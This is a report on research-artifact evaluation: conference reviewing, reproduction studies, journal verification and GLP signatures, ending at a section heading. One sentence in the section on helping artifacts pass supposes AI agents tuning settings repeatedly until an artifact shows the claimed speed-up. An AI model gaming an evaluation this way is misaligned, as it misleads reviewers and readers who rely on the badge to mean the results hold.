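Committee members then bid for artifacts in their areas of expertise, and the chairs assign three or four reviewers to each. Pirelli, who co-chaired the 2022 evaluation and wrote a guide for later chairs, recommends four, because if one fails to finish, the other three can still reach a majority. Krishnamurthi reports that the 2011 committee had two reviewers per artifact.

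Reviewers spend the first week on a test that organisers call "kick the tires". They install the scheduler, run a small job and make sure they have suitable GPUs or can log in to the authors' machine. The authors can supply anything missing, and the chairs can pass the artifact to someone with better equipment. In Pirelli's procedure, reviewers also tell the authors which results they will reproduce for each claim. This helps everyone plan the use of shared machines, but authors then know in advance what reviewers will look at.

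OOPSLA rejects an artifact that reviewers still cannot install after this phase, but errors the authors fix in time do not count against it. Typical problems are required software that the authors forgot to list, and artifacts that are supposed to run on any Unix-like system but fail on a Mac.

EuroSys then allows 13 days for the full evaluation and the decision. A reviewer goes through the appendix claim by claim, runs both schedulers on the same jobs and compares the times with those in the paper. OOPSLA reviewers may also change the inputs slightly to test an artifact's limits, and they search machine-checked proofs for steps left unproved.

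If an artifact crashes on one reviewer's machine, sysartifacts' *Evaluator guide* advises reviewers to first ask one another whether they have had the same problem and compare their set-ups. If the fault is in the code, a reviewer reports it anonymously through the submission website and the authors upload a corrected version. These exchanges are a large part of the work. At EuroSys 2022, according to the chairs' report, 65 reviewers wrote 116 reviews and about 1,000 comments on 33 artifacts, or about 30 comments per artifact.

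If two reviewers see the 30% gain and a third sees none, they have to agree on a verdict, and the chairs appoint one of them to lead the discussion. The authors then deposit the final version of the artifact in a permanent archive. D'Elia and colleagues have seen several authors accidentally delete key scripts or data while tidying up at this stage, and they credit thorough reviewers with noticing the deletions.

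### How many hours does a review take?

*For Reviewers*, from the computer architecture and systems conference ASPLOS, estimates that reviewers for the 2027 edition will handle two or three artifacts in each of two rounds and spend 10 to 15 hours per round, or about five hours per artifact.

Few measured figures exist, and the best come from SC21, the 2021 edition of a large supercomputing conference. *Expanding the Scope of Artifact Evaluation at HPC Conferences*, by its organisers Malik, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2022), reports that reviewers spent an average of 13 hours on each artifact, with answers ranging from zero to 30 hours. Reviewers had three or four artifacts each, so the evaluation took them 40 to 50 hours. Most said they would prefer two.

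Only 14 of the 48 committee members answered the survey, so the average is rough. If those 14 were typical, the 133 reviews assigned for 69 papers took about 1,700 hours in total. That is close to one person's working year, or about 25 hours per paper.

One workshop participant's comparison in *Report on Challenges of Practical Reproducibility for Systems and HPC Computer Science* (Keahey, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) suggested that an artifact can take longer to review than six papers. The report also cites a study of 744 papers on machine-learning security, in which re-running all the included artifacts took about eight person-years. At 1,800 hours a year, that is about 19 hours per paper, and more per artifact if some papers had none. ASPLOS's five hours look optimistic by comparison, unless its reviewers do a much lighter check.

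Reviewers also have fewer days to fit those hours into. The table shows how long EuroSys allowed from artifact submission to decision and the share of submitted artifacts that earned the Reproduced badge, using counts from D'Elia and colleagues.

| Year | Days from submission to decision | Artifacts that earned Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 60 (25 for revised papers) | 64% |
| 2022 | 47 | 61% |
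| 2023 | 44 in spring, 42 in autumn | 25% |
| 2024 | 43 in spring, 18 in autumn | 36% |
| 2025 | 19 in spring, 20 in autumn | 47% |

The share was lowest in 2023, when reviewers had more than 40 days, and nearly twice as high in 2025, when they had about 20, so less time did not always mean a lower share. Authors may have submitted better artifacts in 2025, or reviewers may have required less evidence, but we can't tell which from the badge counts.

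The schedule is tight because evaluation must fit between a paper's acceptance and the deadline for its final version. D'Elia and colleagues suggest that authors start preparing artifacts once their paper survives the first round of review, but they think the only lasting solution is to separate the evaluation from the paper's deadline. This would also help reviewers who need scarce equipment. Keahey and colleagues note that reserving time on a shared research cluster can take a few weeks, while reviewers for the 2024 conferences OSDI and USENIX ATC had 16 days in total.

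Organisers have managed the workload mainly by recruiting more reviewers, which leaves each with fewer artifacts. The USENIX Security committee grew from 37 members in 2020 to 252 in 2025, and EuroSys's reached 98 in 2025. Pirelli advises no more than two full evaluations per person, having found that a higher load leads to poor reviews or overworked reviewers. OOPSLA still assigns each reviewer three to five artifacts.

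Rapid recruitment also means that most reviewers are new. Only 11 members of the 2025 EuroSys committee had served the year before. According to De Viti and colleagues, participants in the HotOS panel worried that first- and second-year doctoral students can check whether an artifact is available and runs, but may lack the expertise to test its results thoroughly. They also complained that reviewers who do the job badly face no consequences. EuroSys is a partial exception, since poor reviews kept a few people from serving in a second round, but losing unpaid work is a mild sanction.

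Timperley and colleagues suggest "lazy second evaluation", in which a second person looks at an artifact only if the first has concerns. This could save nearly half the labour at a conference with two reviewers per artifact. The second reviewer would catch cases where the first had wrongly failed an artifact, for example because of a faulty installation, but an artifact that the first passed too easily would not get a second review.

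### What limits the depth of a review?

Reviewers spend much of their time getting the artifact to run. Half of the SC21 reviewers who answered the survey ran into failures during the evaluation, and more than half had trouble finding adequate hardware. They wrote to authors mainly about build problems, thin documentation and which results they were supposed to reproduce.

Time also limits how many experiments reviewers can run. OOPSLA advises authors to keep installation to about half an hour and the rest of the evaluation to a few hours. If the experiments take days, authors can consider a screencast, a video of the program running. Malik and colleagues found that screencasts made some artifacts much easier to evaluate, but pointed out that the reviewer then checks nothing independently.

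The check is also limited because authors choose which claims to list. If the scheduler team lists its 30% gain on short jobs but omits its results for long ones, the reviewers may never test long jobs. EuroSys tried a partial remedy in 2022 by having the committee that selected the papers summarise the main claims of some of them for the artifact reviewers. The reviewers found these summaries useful but sometimes struggled to match them to the authors' lists. D'Elia and colleagues want paper reviewers to state which results they expect the artifact to support, and eventually to publish those expectations with the paper.

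In 2022, many EuroSys authors let reviewers run artifacts on the authors' machines. Guilloteau, Poquet and colleagues (2024) argue in *Artifact Evaluations as Authors and Reviewers* that this does not prove that anyone could install the artifact elsewhere. They recommend public research clusters, which only about 9% of authors used at the supercomputing conference SC24. The EuroSys chairs concluded that they should allow authors' machines only when an artifact needs hardware that academic clouds do not have.

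Even when an artifact runs without errors on neutral hardware, the reviewer must decide whether the results agree with the paper. Keahey and colleagues observe that two people can disagree about whether a graph shows the same trend, and that authors often omit the error bars or confidence intervals that would help settle it. Some EuroSys reviewers found the Reproduced badge too "binary", because readers may take it to mean that every claim was fully reproduced.

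Guilloteau and colleagues would also like reviewers to look at the code's history. They are wary of a repository uploaded all at once just before the deadline, because it holds no evidence of where the paper's data came from. They also want authors to publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of each output file, so that reviewers can check whether their own files are identical. This method fails if the output includes measurements that vary from run to run, as the scheduler's timings would.

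*Rethinking Artifact Evaluation for Software Engineering in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) argues that reviewers often need specialist knowledge and time to understand a complicated chain of code, data and infrastructure. Even with better packaging, good documentation and helpful authors, they may be unable to judge within the usual schedule how well an artifact supports a paper.

### Helping artifacts pass

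Reviewers are meant to help artifacts pass if they can. ASPLOS says its philosophy is to help authors improve problematic artifacts and pass, and OOPSLA says that "almost all artifacts are accepted for at least one badge". In secartifacts' *Evaluator guide* for USENIX Security 2023, the organisers wrote that an artifact should miss a badge only if time ran out before the authors could reasonably deal with the reviewers' concerns, or if the authors were unresponsive or unreasonable. Read literally, this gives reviewers no grounds to refuse a badge because an artifact runs perfectly but contradicts the paper.

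This approach is reasonable. Failing an artifact over a missing library would tell readers little about the paper, because a missing library is not evidence about whether, for example, a scheduler is faster. Fixing the problem also spares later users the same trouble. At EuroSys in 2022, reviewers' comments led to corrections in some papers as well as in the artifacts.

Before the SC21 conference chose its papers, committee members read the authors' descriptions of their artifacts and rated 101 of 297 inadequate. After discussions with the authors, who updated 87 descriptions, only seven were still inadequate. Malik and colleagues believe that authors are most willing to improve an artifact at this stage, while still working on the paper, and that a fixed standard could feel like policing and do more harm than good.

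Guilloteau and colleagues object to what they call "awarding badges at all costs". They say chairs should not push reviewers to give badges, and ask whether an artifact deserves one if only one reviewer reproduced the results. They think reviewers and authors should not need to exchange messages about a well-made artifact. Participants in the workshop that Keahey and colleagues describe worried that reviewers could end up doing most of the packaging themselves. The artifact might then work once, with a lot of help, and still be impractical for anyone else to use.

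Guilloteau and colleagues complain that the artifact of an accepted paper can't be resubmitted if it fails, whereas a rejected paper can be revised and sent to another conference. Chairs have a good reason to be lenient as long as a failure is final.

The kind of repair matters more than the number of messages. If the scheduler team corrects a file path, the re-run is as good a test as before. But if the first run shows no speed-up and the team adjusts settings until it does, the reviewer has tested a program tuned to pass, and readers still see the same badge. Such tuning would be a particular concern with AI agents, which could try many adjustments between messages.

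A short public report on what reviewers ran and what the authors changed would let readers tell the cases apart. SC24 allowed reviewers to publish such reports, and EuroSys had them write public summaries in 2022. Guilloteau and colleagues consider such reports an excellent way to warn future users about an artifact's pitfalls.

### Paid checks at journals

Some journals in economics and political science pay people to re-run the analysis before they publish an article. The American Economic Association (AEA), which has eight journals, runs the largest operation. It has required authors to provide their data and code since 2004, but for years nobody at the journals ran the code. *Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification* (Vilhuber, Son and colleagues, 2022) reports that in several studies of economics articles, at least half of the data and code packages did not fully reproduce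 the results. Lars Vilhuber became the AEA's first data editor in 2018 and set up a laboratory at Cornell University to check articles before final acceptance.

Undergraduates do most of the reviewing. In early 2022 they earned $13.45 an hour and worked up to ten hours a week in term time. They train on test cases, starting with a fake article whose code needs an add-on that isn't mentioned. Another test case relies on confidential Scandinavian data, so the students must judge the documentation without running the code.

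A student working on a real case checks where the data came from and whether the authors have supplied the code for the article's tables, figures and numbers, then follows the authors' instructions as closely as possible. According to the AEA Data Editor's *What to expect next*, the team does this and writes its report without contacting the authors. A more experienced student and the data editor review the report before the authors see it. If the authors need to change something, they resubmit and the laboratory checks again.

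The journals therefore have a written account of what happened before anyone repaired the package. In most reports, the laboratory asks for improvements, usually to fix incomplete descriptions of the data and small faults in the code, such as a folder that the program needs but does not create. A package that needs correction can still have correct results. According to the AEA Data Editor's *Impacts of AEA data editing*, the laboratory has written 4,470 reports on 2,791 manuscripts, and most papers need no more than two rounds.

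Staffing figures from Vilhuber and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the hours spent on each manuscript, which they do not report. If 15 to 20 students each worked ten hours a week all year, they would spend 19 to 25 hours on each of the 415 manuscripts the laboratory handled in one year. Their wages would be $250 to $340 per manuscript. Supervision, training and computing time would add to the cost, though Cornell provides the computing time free.

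Political science journals report lower figures. The Midwest Political Science Association requires a third-party institute to verify the findings and tables of articles in its *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS). The Odum Institute at the University of North Carolina has done this work, which averages eight person-hours per manuscript, including preparing the files for public release, according to Inside Higher Ed. By May 2021, only 11 of more than 340 AJPS articles had passed at the first attempt. The *Quarterly Journal of Political Science* does its own checks, which take about six hours and cost roughly $180 per paper, though problematic papers need much more.

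A paid check in political science takes about a third as long as the 25 hours volunteers spent on each paper at SC21. One reason is that SC21 assigned about two reviewers to each artifact. Another is that social scientists mostly analyse data with standard statistical software on a desktop computer, while a supercomputing artifact may need a particular processor or hundreds of machines. Machine-learning experiments can resemble either, depending on whether they involve training a large model.

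The journals can hold an article back until the code works, which is their main advantage over conferences. At AJPS, verification adds a median of 53 days to publication. Authors spend much of that time on revisions, but the first report takes a median of 20 days, as long as EuroSys now allows for the whole evaluation. A conference with a fixed date would have to finish the checks after that date, as SIGMOD does.

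Vilhuber and colleagues warn that a package can be reproducible and still wrong. But they think a check before publication would have caught the problem that led the *Journal of Finance* to retract an article, which was discovered two years after the article appeared. They also say such a check may be the only chance anyone gets to re-run an analysis based on confidential data. The AEA is still likely to cut the data editor's budget in the coming years.

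## Do badged artifacts work when someone else runs them later?

Fewer than half of the badged artifacts worked in the study that tests this most directly. In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) tried 97 top-badged artifacts from the security conferences PETS and ACSAC, some from 2020 and the others from a more recent year, and 43 ran.

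The team behaved like researchers who wanted to build on someone else's work. They followed the published instructions and did not contact the authors, according to *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, 2026), a news article from the team's institute. If something broke, they looked for a fix online or asked an AI tool, and they generally gave up after an hour.

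| Outcome | Artifacts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, or lacking essential parts | 12 | 12% |
| Needed hardware or software that is not widely available | 23 | 24% |
| Did not run within an hour | 19 | 20% |
| Ran, with ten minutes or more of active effort | 20 | 21% |
| Ran, with less than ten minutes of active effort | 23 | 24% |

The team could not test the 35 artifacts in the first two rows. Of the 62 they could try, 43 ran (69%). A researcher looking for code to build on should expect a success rate of about 44%, the figure for the whole sample, because a missing artifact is as useless as a broken one. The 69% better indicates whether complete code still runs on an ordinary machine.

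Neither figure measures how many results held up, because the team did not assess the papers' claims. The title is also a little misleading about the older artifacts. PETS had a single badge in 2020 and added the Reproduced badge only in 2024, according to secartifacts' *PETS*. For ACSAC in 2020, secartifacts lists only Functional and Reusable badges. The reviewers of those older artifacts may not have compared any output with the paper.

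### Artifacts with and without a badge

Whether 44% is good depends on how artifacts without badges do. *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides a comparison, covering 2,009 papers published from 2013 to 2023 at four security conferences. ACSAC and WiSec started artifact evaluation in 2017, while AsiaCCS and EuroS&P had none.

They found code or data for 579 papers. They set up each artifact in a container (an isolated software environment), followed any instructions and spent up to an hour on repairs. They allowed ten hours if the artifact had to train a model or install very large packages.

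About 35% of the artifacts ran, most of them without any changes. Around half did not run, 11% needed equipment or a licence that the team didn't have, and 3% were still running after ten hours. The paper's counts of artifacts range from 489 to 579, and the 35% seems to be a share of 508, the sum of its totals for the four conferences.

Only 78 papers, or 3.9%, had an artifact that ran and was built to reproduce the paper's results. Because more than 70% of the papers had no artifact at all, and many of the others came with a tool but no script for the experiments, this figure is not a success rate for re-runs. The team was also lenient in some ways, giving an artifact full credit for reproducing only part of a paper and accepting results within 10% of the published ones.

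For ACSAC and WiSec, a chart in the paper breaks down the results from 2017 to 2023 by badge.

| Badge | Artifacts | Ran | Did not run | Could not be tested fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (not submitted for evaluation) | not given | 15% | 67% | 18% |
| Available | 20 | 21% | 42% | 37% |
| Functional | 140 | 53% | 36% | 12% |
| Reproduced | 22 | 64% | 27% | 9% |

The paper's text and chart give different figures. In the text, 48% of the Reproduced artifacts ran without edits and another 19% ran after minor ones, for a total of 67%, but the chart shows 64%. Both totals fit 14 working artifacts, out of 21 in the text and 22 in the chart, so the difference is probably one artifact that only the chart counts. The text also gives 21% as the share of Functional artifacts that needed extra hardware, but its percentages for that badge then add up to 110%, so the chart's 12% is more plausible.

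Artifacts with an Available badge did only slightly better than unsubmitted artifacts, as one would expect, since the badge doesn't require anyone to run the code. The gap between Functional and Reproduced is too small to rely on, since three more failures among the Reproduced artifacts would have closed it.

If we leave out the two Reproduced artifacts that needed special hardware or software, 14 of the other 20 ran (70%). That is almost the same as the 69% in the study by Mirkovic and colleagues, although the two teams sorted their failures differently. Most of these artifacts were probably still quite new, since secartifacts lists 19 Reproduced badges for ACSAC in 2023 and none for 2022. We therefore know very little about how well artifacts with this badge run after five or ten years.

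Some badges did not match what was online. One paper had the Available, Functional and Reproduced badges, but its public artifact produced only supplementary figures. Another had an Available badge but linked to an empty repository. Some artifacts were also better than their badges indicated. A paper on attacks against Intel's secure processor technology had only a Functional badge, perhaps because its authors had never asked for Reproduced, but Olszewski and colleagues reproduced every claim in it.

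### Why did evaluation seem to help at one conference and not the other?

At ACSAC, evaluated artifacts ran more often than unevaluated ones, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 7 to 54 percentage points. At WiSec, the interval is −18 to 27 percentage points, which includes no difference.

Olszewski and colleagues think the most likely reason is how the two committees worked. WiSec asked authors for a virtual machine (a simulated computer with everything installed), a script for each result in the paper, and instructions. The committee tried to reproduce the results and reported the outcome to the authors, who did not revise the artifact.

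ACSAC's evaluation lasted a month, during which reviewers reported problems and authors could make several rounds of fixes. Authors also had to put everything in one repository, explain which part of the artifact belonged to which section of the paper, say how long each part would take to run, and promise to keep the artifact online.

This would be a point in favour of the long exchanges between reviewers and authors that Guilloteau and colleagues distrust. An artifact that works only after many messages might still work for the next person if the authors add the fixes to the public version.

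But the evidence for this explanation is weak. WiSec had fewer than 100 artifacts, so its interval is wide enough to include a real benefit. The estimates, about 31 points at ACSAC and 5 at WiSec, differ by 26 points, but a rough calculation puts the margin of error on that difference at 33 points, so ACSAC's process may be no better than WiSec's.

The conferences also publish different kinds of research. WiSec specialises in wireless and mobile security, and more than a quarter of its artifacts needed hardware or a licence that the team lacked, compared with about a tenth at ACSAC. ACSAC also grew over the period while WiSec stayed about the same size, and ACSAC may have had more people and money for evaluation.

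### The earlier study of machine-learning papers

Several of the same researchers had already studied larger security conferences in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023). They looked at 744 machine-learning security papers published at USENIX Security, CCS, IEEE S&P and NDSS between 2013 and 2022. They found code for 298 of the papers and got 44% of it to run.

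They tested whether papers were more likely to come with code after artifact evaluation began in 2020. The share of papers with code did not change significantly (p = 0.068), but the test had little power to detect an effect because it covered all four conferences and only USENIX Security had an evaluation committee in those years.

Among artifacts with available code at USENIX Security, those that went through evaluation worked more often than those that did not, but there were too few artifacts for a statistical test. The study is therefore not evidence that evaluation has no effect on quality.

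In its introduction, the paper concludes from the availability test that committees "have yet to achieve their intended goals", but in a chart caption it credits the USENIX committee with increasing the proportion of artifacts that worked. The data don't establish either claim.

The team also followed the artifact appendices of 19 papers that USENIX Security had evaluated in 2022, and agreed with the committee's badges for 15 of them. Most of the disagreements arose because the committee had access to data that the public could not get, or because an installation script was out of date or left out a package. Those installations usually failed near the end. The result was better than in the later studies, probably because the artifacts were at most about a year old and the team had the same instructions as the original reviewers.

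### Does evaluation make artifacts better?

Badged artifacts run more often than others, but selection alone would make this true, even if evaluation improved nothing. Authors decide whether to take part, and those with tidy, well-documented code have the least reason to stay out. The committee then withholds the Functional badge from artifacts that it can't run.

Some of the advantage of evaluated artifacts at ACSAC could also come from their age, if newer artifacts are both more likely to run and more likely to have been evaluated. More than 90% of ACSAC's available artifacts went through evaluation in the last two years of the study. Across the four conferences, the share of papers with running code rose from less than 1% in 2013 to 21% in 2023.

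The badge is a useful signal to a reader choosing between two artifacts, wherever an artifact's quality came from. The source of that quality does matter to a conference deciding whether evaluation is worth reviewers' time, which seems to have been about 1,700 hours at SC21.

In the broadest comparison, *A Retrospective Study of One Decade of Artifact Evaluations*, Winter, Timperley and colleagues (2022) studied 3,650 articles from 64 editions of software engineering and programming languages conferences between 2011 and 2020. They measured several benefits that authors and users might hope to gain from evaluation, but did not run the artifacts.

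One was citations. They compared papers with evaluated artifacts to papers from the same conference and year with unevaluated artifacts or none, accounting for page length and open access where these mattered. Papers with evaluated artifacts did not have significantly more citations at any of the 64 editions. The only significant differences were at two editions, where short papers with an unbadged artifact had more citations than short papers without one.

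The results for availability were more encouraging. This table shows how many of the artifact links in the papers still worked.

| | With Available badge | Without Available badge |
|---|---|---|
| Passed evaluation | 675 of 676 (99.9%) | 431 of 473 (91.1%) |
| No record of passing | 65 of 67 (97.0%) | 1,032 of 1,148 (89.9%) |

Among papers without an Available badge, passing evaluation made almost no difference. The gain comes with the Available badge, and Winter and colleagues make a good case that the badge causes it by requiring a permanent archive. About 23% of links to university websites were broken, compared with 1% of links that used a permanent identifier. The badge is newer than many of the links, so age may explain part of the gain, but the difference between hosts is hard to explain by age alone.

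The team also compared 1,056 GitHub repositories and found that researchers kept working on evaluated artifacts for longer after publication than on unevaluated ones, and changed them more often. The differences were statistically significant but modest. Someone who plans to develop a tool for years has more reason to submit it for evaluation, so the plan may explain both the badge and the maintenance.

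Winter and colleagues compared the documentation of 100 evaluated artifacts and 100 others, all chosen at random. About 85 in each group had a README, the file that introduces a software project. The READMEs of evaluated artifacts averaged 1,389 words, against 645 for the others, though a few of the others had much larger manuals and collections of examples. The researchers suggest that authors who go through evaluation write for someone who wants to repeat the experiments, while some of the others write for people who want to use the tool for something new. Only about half of each group included a licence file.

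The study found no clear difference in reuse between evaluated and unevaluated artifacts. Other researchers' papers linked to 48 of the evaluated artifacts and 40 of the unevaluated ones, but only 61 papers linked to the evaluated artifacts, compared with 138 for the unevaluated ones.

Winter and colleagues say that, except for availability, their findings are associations. A more convincing test of evaluation would keep each artifact as its authors first submitted it, then have outsiders try both that version and the final one a year later. Self-selection by authors could not explain any difference, since both versions would come from the same team. The test would still not measure the effect of preparation that authors do before they submit.

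### What does a one-hour limit measure?

Three of these results depend on a limit of about an hour for repairs. The limit is realistic for a researcher comparing several tools, who will move on if one doesn't work. But an artifact that needs three hours of repairs may contain correct results, so the limit measures how easy an artifact is to use as well as whether it works. Collberg and Proebsting saw the same effect when they lifted their 30-minute limit.

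In *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026) sampled 100 artifacts, some badged and some not, from ICSE papers published between 2015 and 2024. They spent about 650 hours on them. Forty ran completely, 24 ran in part and 36 did not run.

At least 29 of the 40 that ran completely took more than two hours. Under a strict one-hour limit, most of these would probably have counted as failures. In one case the program reported a division by zero, and the two evaluators needed five hours to find out that a command lacked the option that gives a container access to the GPU.

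The first evaluator, who had more than 12 years of experience as a developer, could not get 37 artifacts to run. A second evaluator retried all 37 and got only one to run, and only partially. Most of these failures were evidently not the evaluator's fault, unlike many of the failures on the Arizona list, which volunteers at Brown later disproved.

Committee reviewers have an advantage over these teams because they can ask the authors for help. A later user usually has only the files, so an artifact can legitimately pass evaluation and then fail for the next user even if nothing has changed. Muttakin and colleagues describe an artifact from ICSE 2023 with both the Available and the Reusable badge. A user who tried it in 2024 reported that it kept crashing, and the report was still open, and possibly unanswered, when Muttakin and colleagues looked.

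### Decay and missing parts

Software can also break even if nobody changes its code, because the outside packages it depends on change or disappear. Timperley and colleagues call this "bitrot", and explain that an artifact becomes harder to use as other people's computers grow less like the one its authors used to build it.

Artifacts can stop working quickly. Ballon reports that Mirkovic and colleagues found three artifacts that had worked during evaluation but were unusable four months later. In the 2023 study, Olszewski and colleagues often struggled with artifacts that relied on an old version of the machine-learning library TensorFlow that the standard installer no longer offered. Some of those artifacts were from 2022, so their authors had published them with an already obsolete component.

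Authors can slow this down by recording the exact version of every package, but many do not, even when they earn a badge. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) reports problems with version information in 41.7% of the 12 badged papers from 2024 and 50% of the 34 from 2025, though both samples are small.

Containers and virtual machines go further, because they store the whole software environment. Muttakin and colleagues used a container to recreate a 2012 version of the Ubuntu operating system for one old artifact. But in their 2025 study, Olszewski and colleagues found several containers that could no longer be built, and the code inside them did not run by hand either.

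Links to artifacts also stop working over time. *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* (2024) found that around a third of the artifacts from 2017 were inaccessible, and that links to personal websites and temporary drives failed much more often than links to GitHub or the archive Zenodo. It recommends re-examining valuable artifacts regularly, because a single check before the conference is not enough.

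Still, decay cannot explain most of the failures. If it did, old artifacts would do much worse than new ones. At ICSE, all four artifacts from 2015 and 2016 failed, but 8 of the 11 from 2021 ran completely, compared with 7 of the 22 from 2024. Many artifacts seem to have been incomplete when their authors uploaded them. 78.8% of the artifacts ran when the documentation covered the system requirements, the necessary packages and their versions, compared with 8% when it covered none of these.

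Data are often missing for good reasons. In the 2025 security study, the main obstacles to re-running Reproduced artifacts were unreleased data sets, some of which contained private information about users, and equipment such as Apple AirTags, Android phones and software-defined radios. The committee may have had access to all of this, so its badge could be correct even though nobody else can confirm it.

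Sometimes the thing an experiment measures has changed. In *SoK*, Olszewski, Tucker and colleagues looked at a 2022 paper on websites whose cookies break European privacy law. The paper had won a distinguished artifact award. When they repeated the data collection in January 2025, 14.9% of the web addresses no longer worked, and the sites declared only 42% as many advertising cookies as before. The part of the artifact that doesn't depend on the live web worked much better. In the 2023 study, the team had reproduced the paper's results from one of its stored models in less than ten minutes.

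Another award winner, XCHECK, checks 3D-printed medical devices for tampering by comparing CT scans of them with the original designs. It has a Reproduced badge, but the committee started from the authors' scans, so it would not have noticed a mistake in the scanning. Repeating the whole experiment would have required a 3D printer and a CT scanner. Olszewski and colleagues conclude that a Reproduced badge sometimes covers only the last part of an experiment.

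### How many of the failures are false results?

A re-run casts doubt on a paper only if the code runs as intended and gives a different answer. That was uncommon in the 2023 study. By its counts for each conference, 59 artifacts gave the same results as the paper and 11 gave different ones. Another 66 ran but lacked something the team needed for a comparison, such as an input or a usable output. For example, one program printed only "DONE!" when it was supposed to demonstrate a performance gain.

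Of the artifacts that allowed a comparison, 84% agreed with their papers. The 11 disagreements may not be errors in the papers. The team stopped training models after ten hours, and only 22% of all the artifacts specified which data to use for training and which for testing. A different split can change a model's accuracy even when the code and the original result are sound.

The results from software engineering are worse. Of the 40 ICSE artifacts that ran completely, 26 could be compared with the paper. Fourteen of those (54%) fully reproduced the paper's results, and 12 gave results that differed at least in part. Muttakin and colleagues could not judge another 12 because the authors had not explained how to get from the output to the numbers in the paper, and the last two produced no output. Some of the papers whose results differed may well contain mistakes, but a newer package or an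 incomplete data set can also change a result.

Corrections and retractions would be a more direct sign of false results. None of these studies counted how many badged papers were later corrected or retracted, so there is no estimate of how often badged results turn out to be wrong. Such a count would be hard to interpret, though, because people may examine a paper more closely if its code is easy to run.

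Timing therefore matters when re-runs are used to check agent-run experiments. Years later, a failed re-run could be due to a dead link, a lost data set, an obsolete package or a false result, and it may take days to find out which. Re-running the experiment as soon as the agent has finished, in the same software environment and with the same data, rules out most of the innocent explanations, so whoever submitted the work should then explain any failure.

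Keeping artifacts usable for longer is a different task that nobody is currently responsible for. In *Living Artifacts*, Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) argue that evaluation has improved the availability and quality of artifacts but has not yet led researchers to build on each other's work. They propose putting artifacts on shared public machines, where other researchers could update and extend them.

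Maintenance makes verification harder, because every update takes the code further from the program that produced the published numbers. Under their proposal, the original version would stay in the archive, with links to and from the maintained ones. A researcher who wants to use the method could take the newest version, and someone who doubts the paper could go back to the original.

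## What does a GLP-style signature establish that a re-run does not?

Suppose a company feeds a new food additive to rats for two years to test whether it causes tumours. The regulator cannot repeat the study before deciding on the additive. Good laboratory practice (GLP) lets the regulator rely instead on a named person who is responsible for the study, and on records the laboratory kept during it.

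The GLP rules were a response to fraud. In the 1970s, American inspectors found laboratories that had replaced dead animals without recording it or altered data to match the final report (Schmidtsdorff and Strüh, 2026, *35 Years of GLP in Germany*). A notorious case was Industrial Bio-Test, one of the largest private testing laboratories of the time. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2008) recounts that the US Environmental Protection Agency told 235 chemical companies to re-examine more than 4,000 of the laboratory's tests, and that three men from the laboratory received prison sentences for doctoring data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the first GLP rules in 1978.

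### Who signs, and for what?

The FDA's GLP rules (21 CFR Part 58) give one scientist, the study director, overall responsibility for how staff carry out, analyse and report each study, according to an older copy in the University of Georgia's *Quality Assurance*. The director's duties include making sure that staff follow the approved plan, record and verify the data accurately, note anything unforeseen that might affect the results, and archive the raw data.

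The study officially begins when the director signs the plan and ends when the director signs the final report. The plan is therefore on record before there are any results, and later changes to it also need approval.

The international principles in OECD (1998) explain what the signature on the report means, which the FDA's rules don't. The director signs "to indicate acceptance of responsibility for the validity of the data" and states how far the study complied with GLP. Accepting responsibility for the data doesn't prove them valid, and the director need not have made any of the measurements.

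FDA's *Records and Reports*, which compares the American and international rules, shows that each contributing scientist also signs and dates a separate report, and that any correction to the final report needs a signed amendment giving the reason. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) requires a date and a signature or initials on each data entry, and anyone who changes an entry must leave the original readable.

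The laboratory must also have a quality assurance unit, whose members take no part in the study itself. They inspect the study while it is running, make sure that someone authorised any departures from the plan, and compare the final report with the raw data. The unit then signs its own statement, which goes into the report. According to FDA's *Organization & Personnel*, the American statement lists the dates of the inspections and of the unit's reports to management. The OECD statement also confirms that the report reflects the raw data.

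The unit is independent of the study but answers to the laboratory's management. Government inspectors provide the outside check. If a laboratory refuses an inspection, the FDA will not consider the study in support of an application. The agency can also disqualify a laboratory. FDA inspectors have no automatic right to see the unit's notes on the problems it found, presumably so that the unit will record them frankly. In Germany, inspectors return to each laboratory about every three years, so they probably see few studies in progress.

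### What must an electronic signature show?

Part 11 of the same title, eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), requires a signed electronic record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The system must link the signature to its record so that nobody can move it to another record by ordinary means. Each signature belongs to one person, whose identity the organisation must verify first. The organisation must also have written policies that hold people responsible for actions taken under their signatures.

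An AI agent could not sign under these rules, so a person would have to sign for its work. The signer has to be an individual, and a study director has to be a scientist or other professional with suitable education, training or experience.

That person would find it particularly hard to meet the director's duty, under the OECD principles, to ensure that the computer systems used in a study have been validated, or shown to suit their purpose. A laboratory can validate an averaging program by running it on numbers whose average is known. An agent that writes new code for every experiment is much harder to validate in advance, so the director would have to check each experiment's code or sign on trust.

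### A substitute for repeating the study

GLP does not require anyone to repeat a study, and one of its aims is to make repetition unnecessary. The OECD's *Decision concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data in the Assessment of Chemicals* (1981) requires member countries to accept one another's data if the laboratory followed GLP and the OECD's test guidelines. Schmidtsdorff and Strüh report that 45 countries took part in 2025, and cite an estimate that the system can cut a multinational company's costs and animal experiments by around 70%.

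The records should still let an outsider reconstruct what happened. In the rat study, an auditor could trace a tumour rate in the report back to the notes on each animal. This would expose an invented rat, but not a design flaw that would also affect a repeat of the study with new rats.

When the FDA proposed extending its GLP rules in 2016, it estimated that the change would cost industry an additional $51.9 million a year on average, according to FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies*. RAPS's *FDA proposes new rule to overhaul regulations* gives the range as $34.4 million to $69.3 million. These estimates don't give a cost per study. The money would pay for the procedures, training and record-keeping that give the signature its meaning. The FDA expected better data in return but lacked the information to quantify the benefit.

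### Are compliant studies more likely to be right?

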